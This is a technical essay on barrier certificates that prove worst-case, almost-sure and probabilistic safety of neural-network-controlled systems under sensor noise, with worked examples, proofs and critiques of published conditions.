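# Barrier certificates for the safety of neural-network-controlled stochastic systems under state perturbations

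## The controlled system, the noise and the safety question

A barrier certificate is a function that can prove a system never enters a dangerous state. It gives each state a number, low where the system starts and high where it must not go. If the number cannot climb from low to high as the system moves, the system is safe. If the system behaves partly at random, a function of the same kind can put an upper limit on the probability that it enters a dangerous state. Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas (2007) set out both versions in *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*. One advantage they point out is that the method does not require computing the set of states the system can reach.

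More recently, researchers have applied the method to systems controlled by a trained neural network. Such a network is hard to analyze because it has a continuum of possible inputs, so no one can check its output for each one. In practice, it also acts on imperfect readings. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) addresses both difficulties. Its tool, UniQQ, trains a second neural network as the certificate, then tries to prove by computation that this second network meets the required conditions.

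### The closed loop

The state s is a list of numbers that describes the system at one moment. For a pendulum, it would be an angle and a speed of rotation. At each time step, the controller π, a trained neural network, turns the state into an action, and the dynamics f turn the state and the action into the next state. With perfect sensors, the next state is f(s, π(s)).

In the model of Zhi and colleagues the sensors are not perfect. The controller receives s + δ, where the state perturbation δ is a random draw from a noise distribution μ, fresh at every step and independent of all earlier draws. The next state is then

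f(s, π(s + δ)).

The noise δ perturbs only the state that the controller observes. The system still evolves from its true state s, and the noise causes harm by making the controller choose an action suited to a different state. The set of values δ can take is the support of μ, written W.

A system with a single number for its state is enough to show most of what follows. Let the controller be the small network π(y) = ReLU(−y) − ReLU(y), where ReLU(x) is x for positive x and zero otherwise. This works out to π(y) = −y, so the controller pushes against whatever position it reads. Let the dynamics add half the action to the state. The next state is

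s + 0.5π(s + δ) = 0.5s − 0.5δ.

If s = 0.4 and δ = 0, the next state is 0.2. If δ = −1, the controller reads −0.6 and pushes the state the wrong way, up to 0.7. The noise is uniform on [−r, r], so a larger radius r means a worse sensor. The state space is the interval [−2, 2]. The system starts in the initial set S0, here the states with |s| ≤ 0.5, and must never enter the unsafe set Su, here the states with |s| ≥ 1.

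### Noise in the reading and noise in the motion

Much of the literature instead studies process noise, a random disturbance of the motion itself, such as a gust of wind. In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) study systems with next state f(s, π(s), ω), where ω is this disturbance and the controller reads the state exactly. According to *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), the verification literature has concentrated on controllers that observe the state exactly.

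The mathematical difference between noise in the state the controller observes and noise that acts directly on the system is smaller than it sounds. Once the controller is fixed, f(s, π(s + δ)) is a function of s and a random δ, so a theorem about random transitions applies to both kinds of noise. In the running example, the calculations would be the same if the term −0.5δ represented a gust of wind.

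The effect of the noise does change with the controller, because a state perturbation has to pass through it. A small misreading of the state causes a large error in the action where the controller's output is steep, and no error where it is flat. If the example's controller were replaced by π(y) = −3y, the next state would be −0.5s − 1.5δ. Without noise, the distance to zero would still halve at each step, but the noise term would be three times as large. A gust of wind does not pass through the controller, so retraining the controller would not change the wind's effect in this way.

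A real system usually has both disturbances in its motion and errors in its observed state. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) include both in one model, as separate terms d and e, and look for the worst combination of the two. The causes of e they list include sensor noise, mistakes by a learned vision module, and surroundings such as a tunnel that blocks a GPS signal.

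An attack can also make the observed state differ from the true one. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) let an adversary choose the observed state from a set of states near the true one. They give the example of a car that may hit a wall because it plans its route from a faulty GPS position. In *GUARDIAN*, Rober, Rose and How (2026) simulate an aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second and estimates its position from small camera images. Earlier work had shown that the estimator and controller keep the aircraft on the runway from most starting positions. Rober and colleagues steered it off the edge by altering the images slightly, changing each pixel by at most 0.021.

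Independent draws from a fixed μ model electronic jitter reasonably well, but not the tunnel, where one bad reading follows another. They also do not describe an attacker, who can look at the state before choosing δ. Zhi and colleagues mention attacks among their motives, but a probability they compute under μ holds only for noise that follows μ. A proof that works for every δ in W does not depend on μ, so it also covers an attacker as long as the false readings stay within W.

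### What the model assumes

The state space is compact, which for lists of numbers means closed and bounded, so a fine enough finite grid has a point within any chosen distance of every state.

Both f and π are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the distance between two outputs is at most a fixed multiple, called the Lipschitz constant, of the distance between the inputs. The example's controller has Lipschitz constant 1, and the steeper one above has 3. A network built from ReLU units always has a Lipschitz constant, though it may be huge. With this assumption, a calculation at one grid point also bounds the values at nearby states, which is how a computer can check a condition at infinitely many states.

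The third assumption is that the system never leaves its state space. A certificate is defined only on that space, so its conditions cannot cover states outside it. In the running example, the worst case starts at s = 2 with δ = −r and moves to 1 + 0.5r, which is within the interval only if r ≤ 2. If the sensor is less accurate than that, the example violates the assumption.

Zhi and colleagues require either that μ has bounded support or that the noise is independent across the coordinates of the state. This requirement also helps with the computation, because the computer has to bound an average over all values of δ. In their experiments, they add uniform noise to each coordinate, as in the running example.

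### Three questions about safety

A trajectory is the sequence of states the system passes through from a starting state s0. One can ask whether the system is almost surely safe, meaning that from every s0 in S0 the trajectory enters Su with probability zero. One can also ask for the safety probability, either over unlimited time, which is the chance that the trajectory never enters Su, or over T steps, which is the chance that it has not entered Su by step T.

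"Almost surely" is slightly weaker than "in every case". Take r = 2 and start at s0 = 0. The next state is −0.5δ, which lies in Su only if δ is exactly 2 or exactly −2. Such draws are possible but have probability zero, so one step from 0 is almost surely safe. From s0 = 0.5 the next state is 0.25 − 0.5δ, and any δ below −1.5 takes it into Su. That happens one time in eight. The safety probability therefore depends on the starting state, and a bound for the whole system has to hold for every state in S0. (The formula that Zhi and colleagues print for almost-sure safety in fact rules out every unsafe trajectory, including those with probability zero.)

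The safety probability over T steps cannot increase as T grows, and its limit is the safety probability over unlimited time. The two can differ greatly. In the running example with r = 1.01, if the state climbs to 1 or more for the first time at some step, it was below 1 just before, so the last δ must have been below −1, within 0.01 of its extreme value. The extreme value adds only 0.505, so the previous state must also have been at least 0.99. The climb from S0 takes at least six steps, and the same argument, applied backwards, puts the five earlier draws within 0.03, 0.07, 0.15, 0.31 and 0.63 of the extreme. The chance of six such draws is at most the product of the six widths, each divided by 2.02, the length of the interval that δ comes from. Doubling this product to allow for a fall to −1 shows that the chance of a first entry at any given step is less than two in a hundred million,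 so the chance of one within 100 steps is less than two in a million.

Over unlimited time, though, this system fails with probability 1. Eight draws in a row between −1.01 and −1.008 raise any state between −1 and 1 to at least 1. Such a run is extremely unlikely, but it has the same nonzero chance in every block of eight steps, and there are infinitely many blocks.

UniQQ looks first for a certificate of almost-sure safety, the strongest guarantee, and then for lower and upper bounds on the safety probability over unlimited time. If the lower bound is below a preset threshold, it turns to safety over a fixed number of steps, T. Zero is a correct lower bound for any system, so a lower bound of zero does not show that the system reaches the unsafe set, although Zhi and colleagues write as if it did. Turning to a fixed T is still sensible, because a system like the one with r = 1.01 may be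 usable for a limited time.

### The probability that the proofs need

The expectation (E) of a random quantity is its average weighted by probability. Most of the proofs use a conditional expectation, which is the expected next value given everything that has happened so far. Each δ is independent of the past, so this expectation depends only on the present state. In the running example, the expected next state from s is 0.5s because the noise averages to zero. The expected next value of s² is 0.25s² + r²/12 because the squared noise is never negative and so does not average to zero.

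A supermartingale is a random sequence whose expected next value, given the past, is no greater than its present value. For a submartingale, the expected next value is no smaller than the present one. A martingale, such as a gambler's fortune in a fair game, is both. All three definitions also require each term to have a finite expected absolute value. The values of a function of the state need not form either kind of sequence. With r = 0.6, the expected next value of s² from s = 0.5 is 0.0925, below the present 0.25, but from s = 0 it is 0.03, above the present zero. On average, s² therefore decreases far from the centre and increases close to it.

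A stopping time is a random time that an observer can recognise when it comes, without knowing the future. The first entry into Su is a stopping time, but the last visit to Su is not, because nobody can tell at the time that the system will never return. One can freeze the sequence at a stopping time, so that it keeps the same value from then on. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a system frozen on leaving the safe set. This freezing doesn't change the probability of staying safe, and the proof need not cover what the system would do after a failure.

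The result that turns a supermartingale into a safety probability is Ville's inequality, from 1939. If X₀, X₁, X₂, … is a supermartingale that never goes below zero, then for any c > 0

P(X_t ≥ c for some t) ≤ E[X₀]/c.

Suppose a gambler starts with 20 euros, plays fair games and cannot borrow. The chance of ever holding 100 euros is at most 20/100, or 20 percent, no matter how long the gambler plays or how the gambler bets. If each bet is one euro at even odds and the gambler stops only on reaching 100 euros or zero, the chance is exactly 20 percent, so no smaller bound holds in general.

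To prove this, we freeze the fortune when it first reaches c. The frozen fortune is still a supermartingale, so its expected value at step n is at most E[X₀]. This expected value is also at least c times the chance of having reached c by step n, because the frozen fortune is at least c if it has reached c and nonnegative otherwise. We then divide by c and let n grow, which shows that the chance of ever reaching c is at most E[X₀]/c.

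Markov's inequality gives the same 20 percent bound for the chance of holding 100 euros at one particular moment. Adding up that bound over five moments gives 100 percent, which is useless. As Cao and colleagues put it, Ville's inequality extends the control to the whole trajectory. It requires that the gambler's money never fall below zero. With unlimited credit, a gambler who bets one euro at a time will eventually hold 100 euros with probability one.

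For safety, a function of the state takes the place of the fortune. If the function starts at 0.2, is never negative, is at least 1 everywhere in Su, and does not increase on average before the system enters Su, then the chance of ever entering Su is at most 20 percent.

### Why simulation and bounded-time analysis fall short

In 10,000 simulated runs of the running example with r = 1.01, each 100 steps long, the chance of seeing even one failure is less than 2 percent, although the system is certain to fail eventually. Seeing no failures in 10,000 independent runs does support the claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below roughly 3 in 10,000, but only for runs of that length and for starting states drawn in the same way. Cao and colleagues point out that even rare failures can be catastrophic in robotics or driving, so testing on data alone is not enough. Reachability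 analysis, the other common approach, computes a set that contains every state the system could be in after each step. It covers all the noise values that a simulation would miss, but usually only up to some final time. Lin and colleagues state their guarantee up to a horizon T, and Zhi and colleagues say the same limit applies to the tools Verisig and Polar, which also leave out state perturbations. Methods that replace the system with a finite random model do give probabilities, but Žikelić and colleagues explain that the approximation error builds up at each step, so the model has to grow with the time it covers. Zhi and colleagues cite a case in which verification took up to 50 minutes for seven steps. In the running example with r = 1.01, an exact reachability computation over five steps would find the system safe. Over six steps, it would find that the system can reach Su, but would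 not show that the chance of this is less than two in a hundred million.

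## Proof that no allowed noise leads to the unsafe set

The strongest guarantee that UniQQ looks for rests on an idea from *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004), which studied systems that evolve continuously according to a differential equation with an unknown disturbance d that can take any value in a given set. The certificate B is at most 0 on the initial states and above 0 on the unsafe states. Wherever B equals 0, it must not be increasing, whatever the value of d. A trajectory that starts with B ≤ 0 would have to cross the level B = 0 to reach the unsafe set, and the last condition is meant to prevent this.

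As printed, the conditions in the 2004 paper don't quite guarantee safety. Suppose a point starts at −1 and moves right at speed 1, and the unsafe state is 1. Let B(x) = x³. Then B is −1 at the start and 1 at the unsafe state, and its rate of change, 3x², is zero at x = 0, the only place where B = 0. All the conditions hold, yet the point reaches the unsafe state after two units of time. *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (Zhao, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) rules out this example with a strict version, in which B must be decreasing wherever it equals 0. A more demanding alternative in the 2004 paper, under which B may not increase anywhere, also rules it out.

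The condition has to cover every state with B ≤ 0, not just those at the level B = 0, because a system that moves in steps can jump over that level without landing on it.

### The three conditions and the proof

For the perturbed system f(s, π(s + δ)), Zhi and colleagues require that, for some constant λ with 0 < λ ≤ 1,

1. B(s) ≤ 0 for every s in S0,
2. B(s) > 0 for every s in Su,
3. B(f(s, π(s + δ))) ≤ (1 − λ)B(s) for every state s and every δ in W.

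If such a B exists, no trajectory from S0 ever enters Su. Let s0 be any state in S0 and let δ0, δ1, δ2, … be any values in W. Condition 1 gives B(s0) ≤ 0. If B(s_t) ≤ 0, then (1 − λ)B(s_t) ≤ 0 because 1 − λ ≥ 0, so condition 3 gives B(s_{t+1}) ≤ 0. By induction, B(s_t) ≤ 0 at every step t. Since B is above 0 at every unsafe state, the system never visits one. This holds for unlimited time, although each condition covers at most one step. Zhi and colleagues use the same steps in a proof by contradiction, modelled on one in *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*.

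In the running example, where the next state is 0.5s − 0.5δ, take r = 0.8, B(s) = |s| − 0.9 and λ = 0.5. On S0, B is at most 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4. On Su it is at least 0.1. The worst noise pushes the state away from zero, so the largest possible value of B after one step is

0.5|s| + 0.4 − 0.9 = 0.5|s| − 0.5.

The bound in condition 3 is 0.5(|s| − 0.9) = 0.5|s| − 0.45, so the condition holds at every state with a margin of 0.05. This B is a small neural network, because |s| = ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s) and the −0.9 is a bias in the output layer.

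### What λ does

The proof only requires that B(s) ≤ 0 implies B(next) ≤ 0, which is weaker than condition 3. The factor 1 − λ replaces this implication with a single inequality, which is easier to optimize or to build into a training loss. But the inequality also restricts B at states where B is positive, which the proof doesn't need.

Where B is negative, it may rise by at most a fraction λ of its distance from 0, and where B is positive, it must fall by at least that fraction. In the running example, the worst noise from s = 0 raises B from −0.9 to −0.5, which is 4/9 of the way to 0, so λ must be at least 4/9. From s = 2, B falls only from 1.1 to 0.5 under the worst noise, a drop of 6/11, so λ can be at most 6/11.

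For systems that switch between modes, Prajna and Jadbabaie had already used a multiplier that corresponds to 1 − λ, and suggested the values 0 and 1. With multiplier 0 (λ = 1), every state, including the unsafe ones, must lead to B ≤ 0 in one step, while with multiplier 1 (λ = 0), B may never rise. Zhi and colleagues exclude λ = 0, although the proof also works for it. Prajna and Jadbabaie fix the multiplier in advance so that any weighted average of two functions that satisfy the conditions also satisfies them, which makes the search for a polynomial certificate a convex optimization problem. Training a neural network does not benefit from this, because a network's output is not linear in its weights.

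Many failures are permanent, such as a crash that leaves a car unable to move. If the system can remain in an unsafe state s, condition 3 at that state becomes B(s) ≤ (1 − λ)B(s). With λ > 0, this forces B(s) ≤ 0, which contradicts condition 2. Such a system has no certificate of this form, even if it is safe when started from S0. One remedy is to impose condition 3 only at states outside Su. The proof still works because all the states before a first entry into Su lie outside Su, and condition 3 at those states is enough to ensure that B ≤ 0 at the moment of entry.

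### How much noise a certificate can absorb

For any r below 1, the running example has a certificate, namely B(s) = |s| − c with λ = 0.5, where c is the larger of r and 0.5. At r = 1.5, no certificate exists for any choice of B, λ or network size. If s0 = 0.5 and δ = −1.5, the next state is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, which is unsafe. Condition 1 makes B(0.5) at most 0, and condition 3 then makes B(1) at most 0, but condition 2 requires B(1) to be positive. Less extreme noise can also lead to the unsafe set. Two draws in a row below −1.4 take the system from 0.5 to at least 0.95 and then to at least 1.175, and this happens with probability 1/900.

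Gaussian noise rules out a certificate for this system, however small its standard deviation, because the support W is then the whole real line. From s = 0, the value δ = −2 leads to the unsafe state 1, and condition 3 has to cover it. If the standard deviation is 0.01, this value is 200 standard deviations from the mean and will never occur in practice, but the theorem doesn't depend on how likely a value is. Gaussian noise can also push the system out of its state space, which violates an earlier assumption. A different system might tolerate Gaussian noise if its controller's output is bounded and its dynamics keep the system safe under the worst action the controller could take, because a huge misreading would then do no more harm than a moderate one.

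Because condition 3 does not account for probabilities, it can also fail for a system that is almost surely safe. Suppose the only unsafe state in the running example were the single point s = 1. With r = 1.5, the noise would hit this point with probability zero, yet the extreme draw above would still rule out a certificate. More often, the condition fails because an unsafe trajectory has a positive but negligible probability. Prajna (2005), in *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, warns that a worst-case analysis of a stochastic system usually gives a very conservative answer, namely that the system is not safe. For instance, the example with r = 1.01 has no worst-case certificate, although its chance of failing within 100 steps is below two in a million.

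### Noise chosen by an adversary

The theorem is conservative because its proof must work for every δ in W, but this also makes it useful against attacks. The proof covers any attacker who stays within W, even one who remembers the whole past and knows the controller's weights. For r = 0.8, the running example is therefore safe from an attacker who can shift the sensor reading by up to 0.8 at every step.

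This is close to the state-adversarial model of Zhang and colleagues, whose adversary picks the observed state from a set that corresponds to s + W here. Their set can vary with the state, and the theorem extends to this case if condition 3 ranges over W(s) instead of a fixed W. Zhang and colleagues train controllers to keep earning reward under attack, while a barrier certificate proves that no allowed noise can drive a system with an already trained controller into Su.

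A guarantee against every sequence in W can be stronger than necessary. A miscalibrated sensor has the same error at every step, so an adversary that jumps between −r and r is a poor model of it. Prajna and Jadbabaie point out that if the disturbance can only change slowly, the certificate may depend on the disturbance as well as the state, which makes verification less conservative.

### Looking k steps ahead

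A statement can be true of every state the system reaches and still not be inductive, meaning that a state satisfying it can be followed by one that doesn't. Oumer, Murali and Zamani (2025), in *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, describe this as a common obstacle in verification. It can arise because the statement may also hold at states the system never reaches, and one of those may lead to a violation. k-induction gets around this by assuming that the statement holds at k consecutive states rather than just one.

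Write s_i for the state after i steps from s under noise values δ0, …, δ_{i−1}. A k-inductive certificate for almost-sure safety satisfies

1. B(s_i) ≤ 0 for i = 0, …, k − 1, for every start s in S0 and all noise values in W,
2. B(s) > 0 for every s in Su,
3. if B(s_i) ≤ 0 for all i from 0 to k − 1, then B(s_k) ≤ 0, for every state s and all noise values in W.

The assumption in condition 3 has to stop at i = k − 1, because including i = k would assume the conclusion and make the condition trivially true. The proof is again by induction. Condition 1 gives B ≤ 0 at the first k states. After that, whenever B ≤ 0 at the last k states, B ≤ 0 at the next one too. B therefore never becomes positive, and the system never enters Su.

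For a case where this helps, replace the controller of the running example with the steep one from before, π(y) = −3y, so that the next state is −0.5s − 1.5δ, and let r = 0.1. Consider

B(s) = |s + 0.2| − 0.75,

which is at most 0 exactly on the interval from −0.95 to 0.55. It has the right sign on S0 and on Su. With k = 1 it fails. At s = −0.95, B is 0, and δ = −0.1 takes the system to 0.475 + 0.15 = 0.625, where B is 0.075. No λ can repair this, since (1 − λ) times 0 is 0.

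The same B succeeds with k = 2. One step from S0 leads to a state between −0.4 and 0.4, where B is negative, so condition 1 holds. For condition 3, suppose that s and s_1 both lie between −0.95 and 0.55. Since s is at most 0.55, s_1 is at least −0.275 − 0.15 = −0.425, so s_1 cannot be one of the troublesome states near −0.95. From s_1 the system can only move to a state between −0.425 and 0.3625, where B is negative.

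Condition 3 still contains an "if … then". Zhi and colleagues replace it with the sufficient condition that there are constants τ_0, …, τ_{k−1} ≥ 0 such that

B(s_k) ≤ τ_0 B(s_0) + … + τ_{k−1} B(s_{k−1})

for every state s_0 and all noise values in W. If every B on the right is at most 0, so is the whole right-hand side, and the implication follows. For k = 1, this is the earlier condition with τ_0 = 1 − λ, except that τ_0 may now be 1 or more, so permanent failures no longer cause a contradiction. In the example just given, τ_0 = τ_1 = 0.2 works. Both sides are piecewise linear, so it is enough to compare them at the corners. The tightest case is s_0 = 0.1 and s_1 = −0.2, where the right-hand side is −0.24 and the left-hand side is at most −0.3.

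The steep system also has an ordinary certificate, |s| − 0.9 with λ = 0.5, so its safety can be proved without k-induction. Here k-induction made a flawed candidate usable, which is valuable when the candidate comes out of a training run and is unlikely to have exactly the right shape. In experiments, Zhi and colleagues found 2-inductive certificates in two settings where the search for an ordinary one had failed. Each extra step requires more computation, because the computer must bound B over one more noise value and one more pass through the controller and the dynamics. There is also a version of k-induction for safety probabilities, with different conditions.

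### Must a safe system have a certificate?

A search for a barrier certificate can fail because the system is unsafe, because the search missed a certificate that exists, or because the system is safe but has no certificate. Converse theorems rule out the last case.

*On the Necessity of Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Rantzer, 2005) illustrates the finite-state case with a system of four states, where 1 is initial, 4 is unsafe, and the possible transitions are 1→2, 2→3 and 2→4. A certificate B must be greater at 4 than at 1 and must not increase along any transition. No such B exists here, because the transitions require B(4) ≤ B(2) ≤ B(1). If the last transition is reversed to 4→2, setting B(4) = 1 and B = 0 elsewhere gives a certificate. Prajna and Rantzer show that the search for B and the search for a path from 1 to 4 are dual linear programs, so if there is no certificate, there must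 be a path.

A safe system with infinitely many states and discrete steps still has a certificate if B can be any function. Let B be 0 on every state reachable from S0 under some noise in W, and 1 everywhere else. A reachable state leads only to reachable states, so B(s) ≤ 0 implies B(next) ≤ 0. In this sense, *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) states that, for every k ≥ 1, a system with arbitrary disturbances is safe if and only if it has a k-inductive certificate. The paper's own contribution concerns monotone systems, in which raising the state or the disturbance never lowers the next state. If every state above an unsafe state is also unsafe, a safe monotone system has a monotone certificate, which greatly reduces the number of points to check.

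The function that is 0 on reachable states and 1 elsewhere is of little practical use, because writing it down requires the set of reachable states, which barrier certificates were invented to avoid computing. It is also discontinuous, whereas a ReLU network is continuous, and some safe systems have no continuous certificate. In the running example with the original controller, let r = 1. Under the worst noise, the system goes from 0.5 to 0.75, 0.875, 0.9375 and so on, approaching 1 but never reaching it, so it is safe for every noise sequence in W. A certificate would have to be at most 0 at all these states. If it is continuous, it must also be at most 0 at their limit, 1, which is unsafe, so no ReLU network can certify this system.

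A certificate that also depends on time can prove this system safe. Let B(s, t) = |s| − 1 + 2^{−(t+1)}. At t = 0 this is |s| − 0.5, which is at most 0 on S0. B is positive on Su at every t, and in each step its value is at most half the previous one. *On the Converse Safety Problem for Differential Inclusions* (2022) gives a similar example in continuous time, a smooth safe system for which no continuous function of the state alone meets the usual conditions. The paper therefore introduces time-varying barrier functions.

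The example is safe at r = 1 but unsafe at any larger r. Converse theorems for continuous time exclude such borderline cases in various ways. Ratschan (2017), in *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates*, proves that every robustly safe ordinary differential equation, meaning one that remains safe after a small change to its dynamics, has a barrier certificate. He constructs the certificate from states reachable in finite time. The earlier theorem of Prajna and Rantzer assumes instead that some smooth function strictly decreases along the motion throughout the state space. No such function exists if the system can rest at a point or repeat a loop, and most controllers are designed to bring the system to rest. Prajna and Rantzer suggest removing a region around the resting point, which works if the system can never enter that region or can never leave it, and if the region contains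 no initial or unsafe states.

None of these theorems bounds the size of the network that a certificate might need. If a continuous certificate meets all its conditions with some slack, a large enough network will meet them too, because networks can approximate any continuous function on a compact set.

### Why an average is not enough

Requiring condition 3 only on average over the noise does not imply almost-sure safety, though this weaker condition is much easier to satisfy. The running example with r = 1.5 and the same B(s) = |s| − 0.9 and λ = 0.5 is a counterexample. The expected distance from zero after one step is (s² + 2.25)/6 if |s| ≤ 1.5 and 0.5|s| otherwise. This is at most 0.5|s| + 0.45, so the expected value of B(next) is at most 0.5B(s) at every state. But from s = 0.5, the system enters the unsafe set within two steps with probability at least 1/900.

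The same mistake appears in work on continuous-time systems. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) claims to prove that two kinds of barrier function guarantee safety with probability 1 when the controller knows the true state. One of them, the zero control barrier function, is a function h that is positive inside the safe set and whose expected rate of change is at least −h. With h = −B, this is an averaged form of condition 3. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refutes the claim with Brownian motion, the continuous-time random walk. Let h(x) = x, so the safe states are x ≥ 0. The expected rate of change of h is 0, which is at least −x whenever x is positive, so the condition holds. Brownian motion nevertheless goes below zero and leaves the safe set.

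The original proof splits time at the moments when h crosses a chosen level and derives a bound on each interval in turn. These intervals need not cover all of time, as So and colleagues show. Once Brownian motion reaches the level, it crosses it infinitely often within any length of time, however short, so all the later crossing times coincide and the induction cannot continue past that moment. At least five later papers had relied on the result.

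The other kind, the reciprocal barrier function, grows to infinity at the edge of the safe set. So and colleagues give a new proof that it does guarantee safety with probability 1. However, unless the noise fades near the edge, the controller's push back towards safety must grow without limit as h approaches 0, and it must grow fast enough. With constant noise, a push of strength 1/√h still leaves a positive probability of reaching the edge, whereas a push of 1/h does not. A real motor can deliver neither, because both are unbounded. The discrete-time theorem avoids this problem by requiring condition 3 for each δ in W separately, which is feasible only when the noise has a limited effect in one step.

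## Proof of a safety probability over unlimited time

To obtain a probability instead of a worst-case guarantee, Zhi and colleagues average the transition condition over the noise, so that B can take the place of the gambler's fortune in Ville's inequality. For some constant ε between 0 and 1, they require

1. B(s) ≥ 0 for every state s,
2. B(s) ≤ ε for every s in S0,
3. B(s) ≥ 1 for every s in Su,
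4. E[B(next)] ≤ B(s) for every s outside Su,

where E[B(next)] is the expected value of B one step after s. If such a B exists, a system that starts at s0 stays out of Su for ever with probability at least 1 − B(s0). This is at least 1 − ε for every start in S0.

Let κ be the step at which the system first enters Su, with κ infinite if it never does. Define the frozen sequence as B(s_0), B(s_1), B(s_2), … up to step κ, with every later term equal to B(s_κ). Before κ the state lies outside Su, so by condition 4 the expected next value is at most the current one. After κ the sequence is constant. The frozen sequence is therefore a supermartingale, and it is nonnegative by condition 1. If the system enters Su, the frozen sequence reaches at least 1 by condition 3. By Ville's inequality with c = 1, the probability that the system ever enters Su is therefore at most B(s_0).

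If B(s0) = 0, the theorem gives almost-sure safety. It can do so even when no worst-case certificate exists, as in the running example with r = 1.5 and the single unsafe state s = 1. Let B be 1 at that state and 0 everywhere else. Then E[B(next)] = 0 from every state, and all four conditions hold with ε = 0.

### A walk with two ends

A system with five states, numbered 0 to 4, has a safety probability strictly between 0 and 1. In states 1, 2 and 3 the controller tries to step down, but with probability 1/3 the noise makes it step up instead. At 0 and at 4 the system stays put for ever. State 4 is unsafe. Let

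B(i) = (2^i − 1)/15,

which takes the values 0, 1/15, 3/15, 7/15 and 1. From state i, the expected next value is

(1/3)(2^{i+1} − 1)/15 + (2/3)(2^{i−1} − 1)/15 = (2^i − 1)/15,

so condition 4 holds with equality. A system that starts in state 1 is safe for ever with probability at least 14/15, or about 93.3 percent.

The simpler function B(i) = i/4 is also a valid certificate, because its expected value falls by 1/12 in each step from states 1, 2 and 3. It proves only that a system starting in state 1 stays safe with probability at least 3/4.

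### Why the smallest certificate is the exact probability

No certificate can prove a safety probability above 14/15, because the exact probability of reaching state 4 from state 1 is 1/15. Dynamic programming, which builds up a probability one step at a time, explains this limit. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates* (Chen, Li and Yin, 2025) uses it to study certificates for a fixed number of steps, and the argument extends to unlimited time.

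Let v_0 be 1 on Su and 0 elsewhere. Given v_n, let v_{n+1} be 1 on Su and E[v_n(next)] elsewhere. Then v_n(s) is the probability that a system starting at s enters Su by step n. In the walk, v_n(1) is 1/27 ≈ 0.037 for n = 3, 13/243 ≈ 0.053 for n = 5 and 133/2187 ≈ 0.061 for n = 7, and it approaches 1/15 ≈ 0.067 as n grows.

Every valid B lies above every v_n. By conditions 1 and 3, B ≥ v_0. If B ≥ v_n everywhere, then outside Su

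B(s) ≥ E[B(next)] ≥ E[v_n(next)] = v_{n+1}(s),

and on Su both B ≥ 1 and v_{n+1} = 1. By induction B ≥ v_n for all n. As n grows, v_n rises to V, the probability of ever entering Su, so B ≥ V. This proves the lower bound on safety a second time, without Ville's inequality. V also meets all the conditions itself. It is nonnegative, it equals 1 on Su, and outside Su it equals its own expected next value, because the chance of failing from s is the average of the chances of failing from the states that may follow. V is therefore the smallest valid certificate.

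The four conditions are therefore necessary as well as sufficient if B can be any function. If every initial state in S0 has a safety probability of at least 1 − ε, then V is a certificate that proves it. However, V can have jumps, so a neural network may be unable to represent it and will then give a looser bound.

The conditions allow B to be far above V, though. For any system, the constant function B = 1 meets all of them with ε = 1, which proves only that the safety probability is at least zero. A training procedure therefore also needs to encourage small values of B on S0.

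### An upper bound, and a condition that no function can meet

If a certificate gives a lower bound of 75 percent on the probability of safety, the true probability may be no higher, or the certificate may be too weak to prove a higher one. An upper bound on the probability helps to distinguish these cases. It requires a function that lies below V instead of above it.

Reversing the inequalities is not enough. The constant B = 1 satisfies B ≤ 1 on Su and B(s) ≤ E[B(next)] elsewhere, so for any system at all it would "prove" certain failure. Zhi and colleagues avoid this with a factor γ strictly between 0 and 1. They require 0 ≤ B ≤ 1 everywhere and

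B(s) ≤ γE[B(next)] for every s outside Su,

and conclude that safety has probability at most 1 − B(s0). In the walk, the condition at state 0 becomes B(0) ≤ γB(0), which forces B(0) = 0. A safe resting place can no longer carry a positive value.

In the proof, the sequence γ^t B(s_t), frozen at κ, is a submartingale, so its expected value at step n is at least B(s0). The frozen value is at most 1 if the system has entered Su by step n, and at most γ^n otherwise. Hence

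B(s0) ≤ P(κ ≤ n) + γ^n.

As n grows, γ^n vanishes, which leaves B(s0) ≤ P(κ < ∞), the probability of ever entering Su.

The same reasoning shows that the best possible B is the expected value of γ^κ, counted as zero if the system never fails. A later failure therefore counts for less than an early one, and this reduction shrinks as γ approaches 1. In the walk, the best value at state 1 is γ³/(27 − 12γ²). This gives an upper bound on the safety probability of 95.8 percent with γ = 0.9 and 93.6 percent with γ = 0.99, compared with the exact value of 93.3 percent.

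Theorem 3, as printed by Zhi and colleagues, also requires B ≥ ε on S0 and B ≤ ε' on Su, for constants 0 ≤ ε' < ε ≤ 1. No function can satisfy these two conditions together with the others. Let M be the least upper bound of B over all states. Outside Su, B(s) ≤ γE[B(next)] ≤ γM, and on Su, B ≤ ε', so M is at most the larger of γM and ε'. If M were above ε', it would be positive and at most γM, which is impossible because γ < 1. So B ≤ ε' < ε everywhere, which contradicts the requirement that B ≥ ε on S0.

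The two conditions make B high on the initial set S0 and low on the unsafe set Su, but a lower bound on the probability of failure has to get its positive values from Su. The printed proof never uses the condition on Su, and deleting that condition repairs the theorem. The condition B ≥ ε on S0 then limits the safety probability to at most 1 − ε from every initial state. Zhi and colleagues report upper bounds for four systems, but the networks used to compute them cannot have satisfied the printed conditions.

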